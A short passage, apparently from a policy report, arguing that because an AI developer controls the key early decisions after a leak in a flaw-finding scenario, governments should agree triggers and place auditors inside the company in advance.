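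In the flaw-finding example, the developer makes or can block all four of the highest-ranked decisions, most of them before any official has heard of the leak. The developer also loses the most from bad news. These are strong reasons to agree on triggers and place auditors inside the company before a leak happens, since a government that waits for the company to call may be able to influence only the decisions in the lower half of the list.
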